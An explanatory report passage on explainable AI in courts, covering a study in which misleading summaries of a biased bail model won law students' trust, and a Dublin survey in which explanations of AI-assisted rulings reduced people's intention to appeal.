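For other tasks, studies disagree about whether to add a whole-model explanation to a single-case one. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the studies in favour involved predictions that readers could not check for themselves, such as the risk of reoffending. When readers could judge the text for themselves, whole-model explanations added to their workload without improving their performance.

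This makes sense for a lawyer who is sorting documents and can read each one. It does not help an auditor, because reading a judgment can show whether the classifier's answer was right, but not whether the classifier based that answer on a place name.

### Trust in a model that people would reject

The clearest evidence of unjustified trust comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019). They built a model to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail, and designed it to use race and gender. It ignored past time in jail and missed court dates, the two facts that law students had most often said such a model should use.

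Forty-one law students were then divided into four groups. One group saw the model's real rules, and each of the others saw a different summary of the whole model. All the students were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender mentioned? | Past jail and missed court dates mentioned? | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Yes | No | 9.1% |
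| First summary | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second summary | No | No | 70% |
| Third summary | No | Yes | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages mean little (9.1% is probably one person in 11). But a rise from about one in ten to at least seven in ten is hard to explain by chance. The students' comments also showed that they mainly looked for race and gender.

All three summaries agreed with the model on at least 97% of cases, so readers could not have spotted the problem from the fidelity scores. The researchers told students beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this did not help. A summary can replace race with other facts about defendants that are closely related to it.

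Letting people ask their own questions did seem to help. Another six students could explore different explanations of the same model, including how it treated each race and gender, and only one of them trusted it. The group was tiny, but the result supports the easy precaution of having the court, rather than the supplier, choose which groups an explanation compares.

### Explanations and the decision to appeal

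People who lose a case may also trust an explanation too much. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a case that a court had decided with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports their average answers on seven-point scales.

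Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation.

When a ruling is sound, an explanation that persuades the loser not to appeal spares them the cost and strain of a hopeless case and leaves the court more time for others. But the same explanation may also persuade someone to give up a case they should have won. The release does not mention any comparison between sound and unsound rulings, so the drop in appeals could include both.

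Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and half of each group would normally appeal. The table compares an explanation that reassures everyone equally with one that helps people recognise a wrong ruling.

| Explanation | Appeals against sound rulings | Appeals against wrong rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Reassures everyone | 360 | 40 | 400 |
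| Helps people recognise a bad ruling | 270 | 80 | 350 |

Both explanations reduce the total, but the first leaves 10 more wrong rulings unchallenged and the second leads to 30 more challenges. A court that counted only the total could not tell whether its explanations informed people or just calmed them.

Two of the Dublin results suggest that much of the effect comes from calming people. First, feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, and a courteous explanation can make people feel respected even if the ruling is wrong. Second, describing how the AI worked in general reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining how it had reached its recommendation. If that holds in real cases, a court could discourage many appeals with a general notice that contains nothing about the losing party's own case. This would defeat the purpose of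 the right to an explanation, which the EU's top court has said is to help people contest decisions.

To help people decide whether to appeal, an explanation probably has to cover more than the model's calculations. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that people also need to know what the system is for and how the organisation uses it. A claimant in the invented tribunal, for instance, has no reason to challenge a score that the judge never looked at.

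Imagining a lost case is also very different from losing one. Someone who has lost a job or a home may care less about a courteous explanation, or may be more willing to accept one because they can't afford to appeal. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process in the UK affected the people whose cases went through it. A court testing a tool could start to fill this gap by randomly giving each losing party one of two accurate explanations. Independent lawyers could then review a sample of the rulings, including some that nobody appealed, to see which explanation led more people to challenge wrong rulings.
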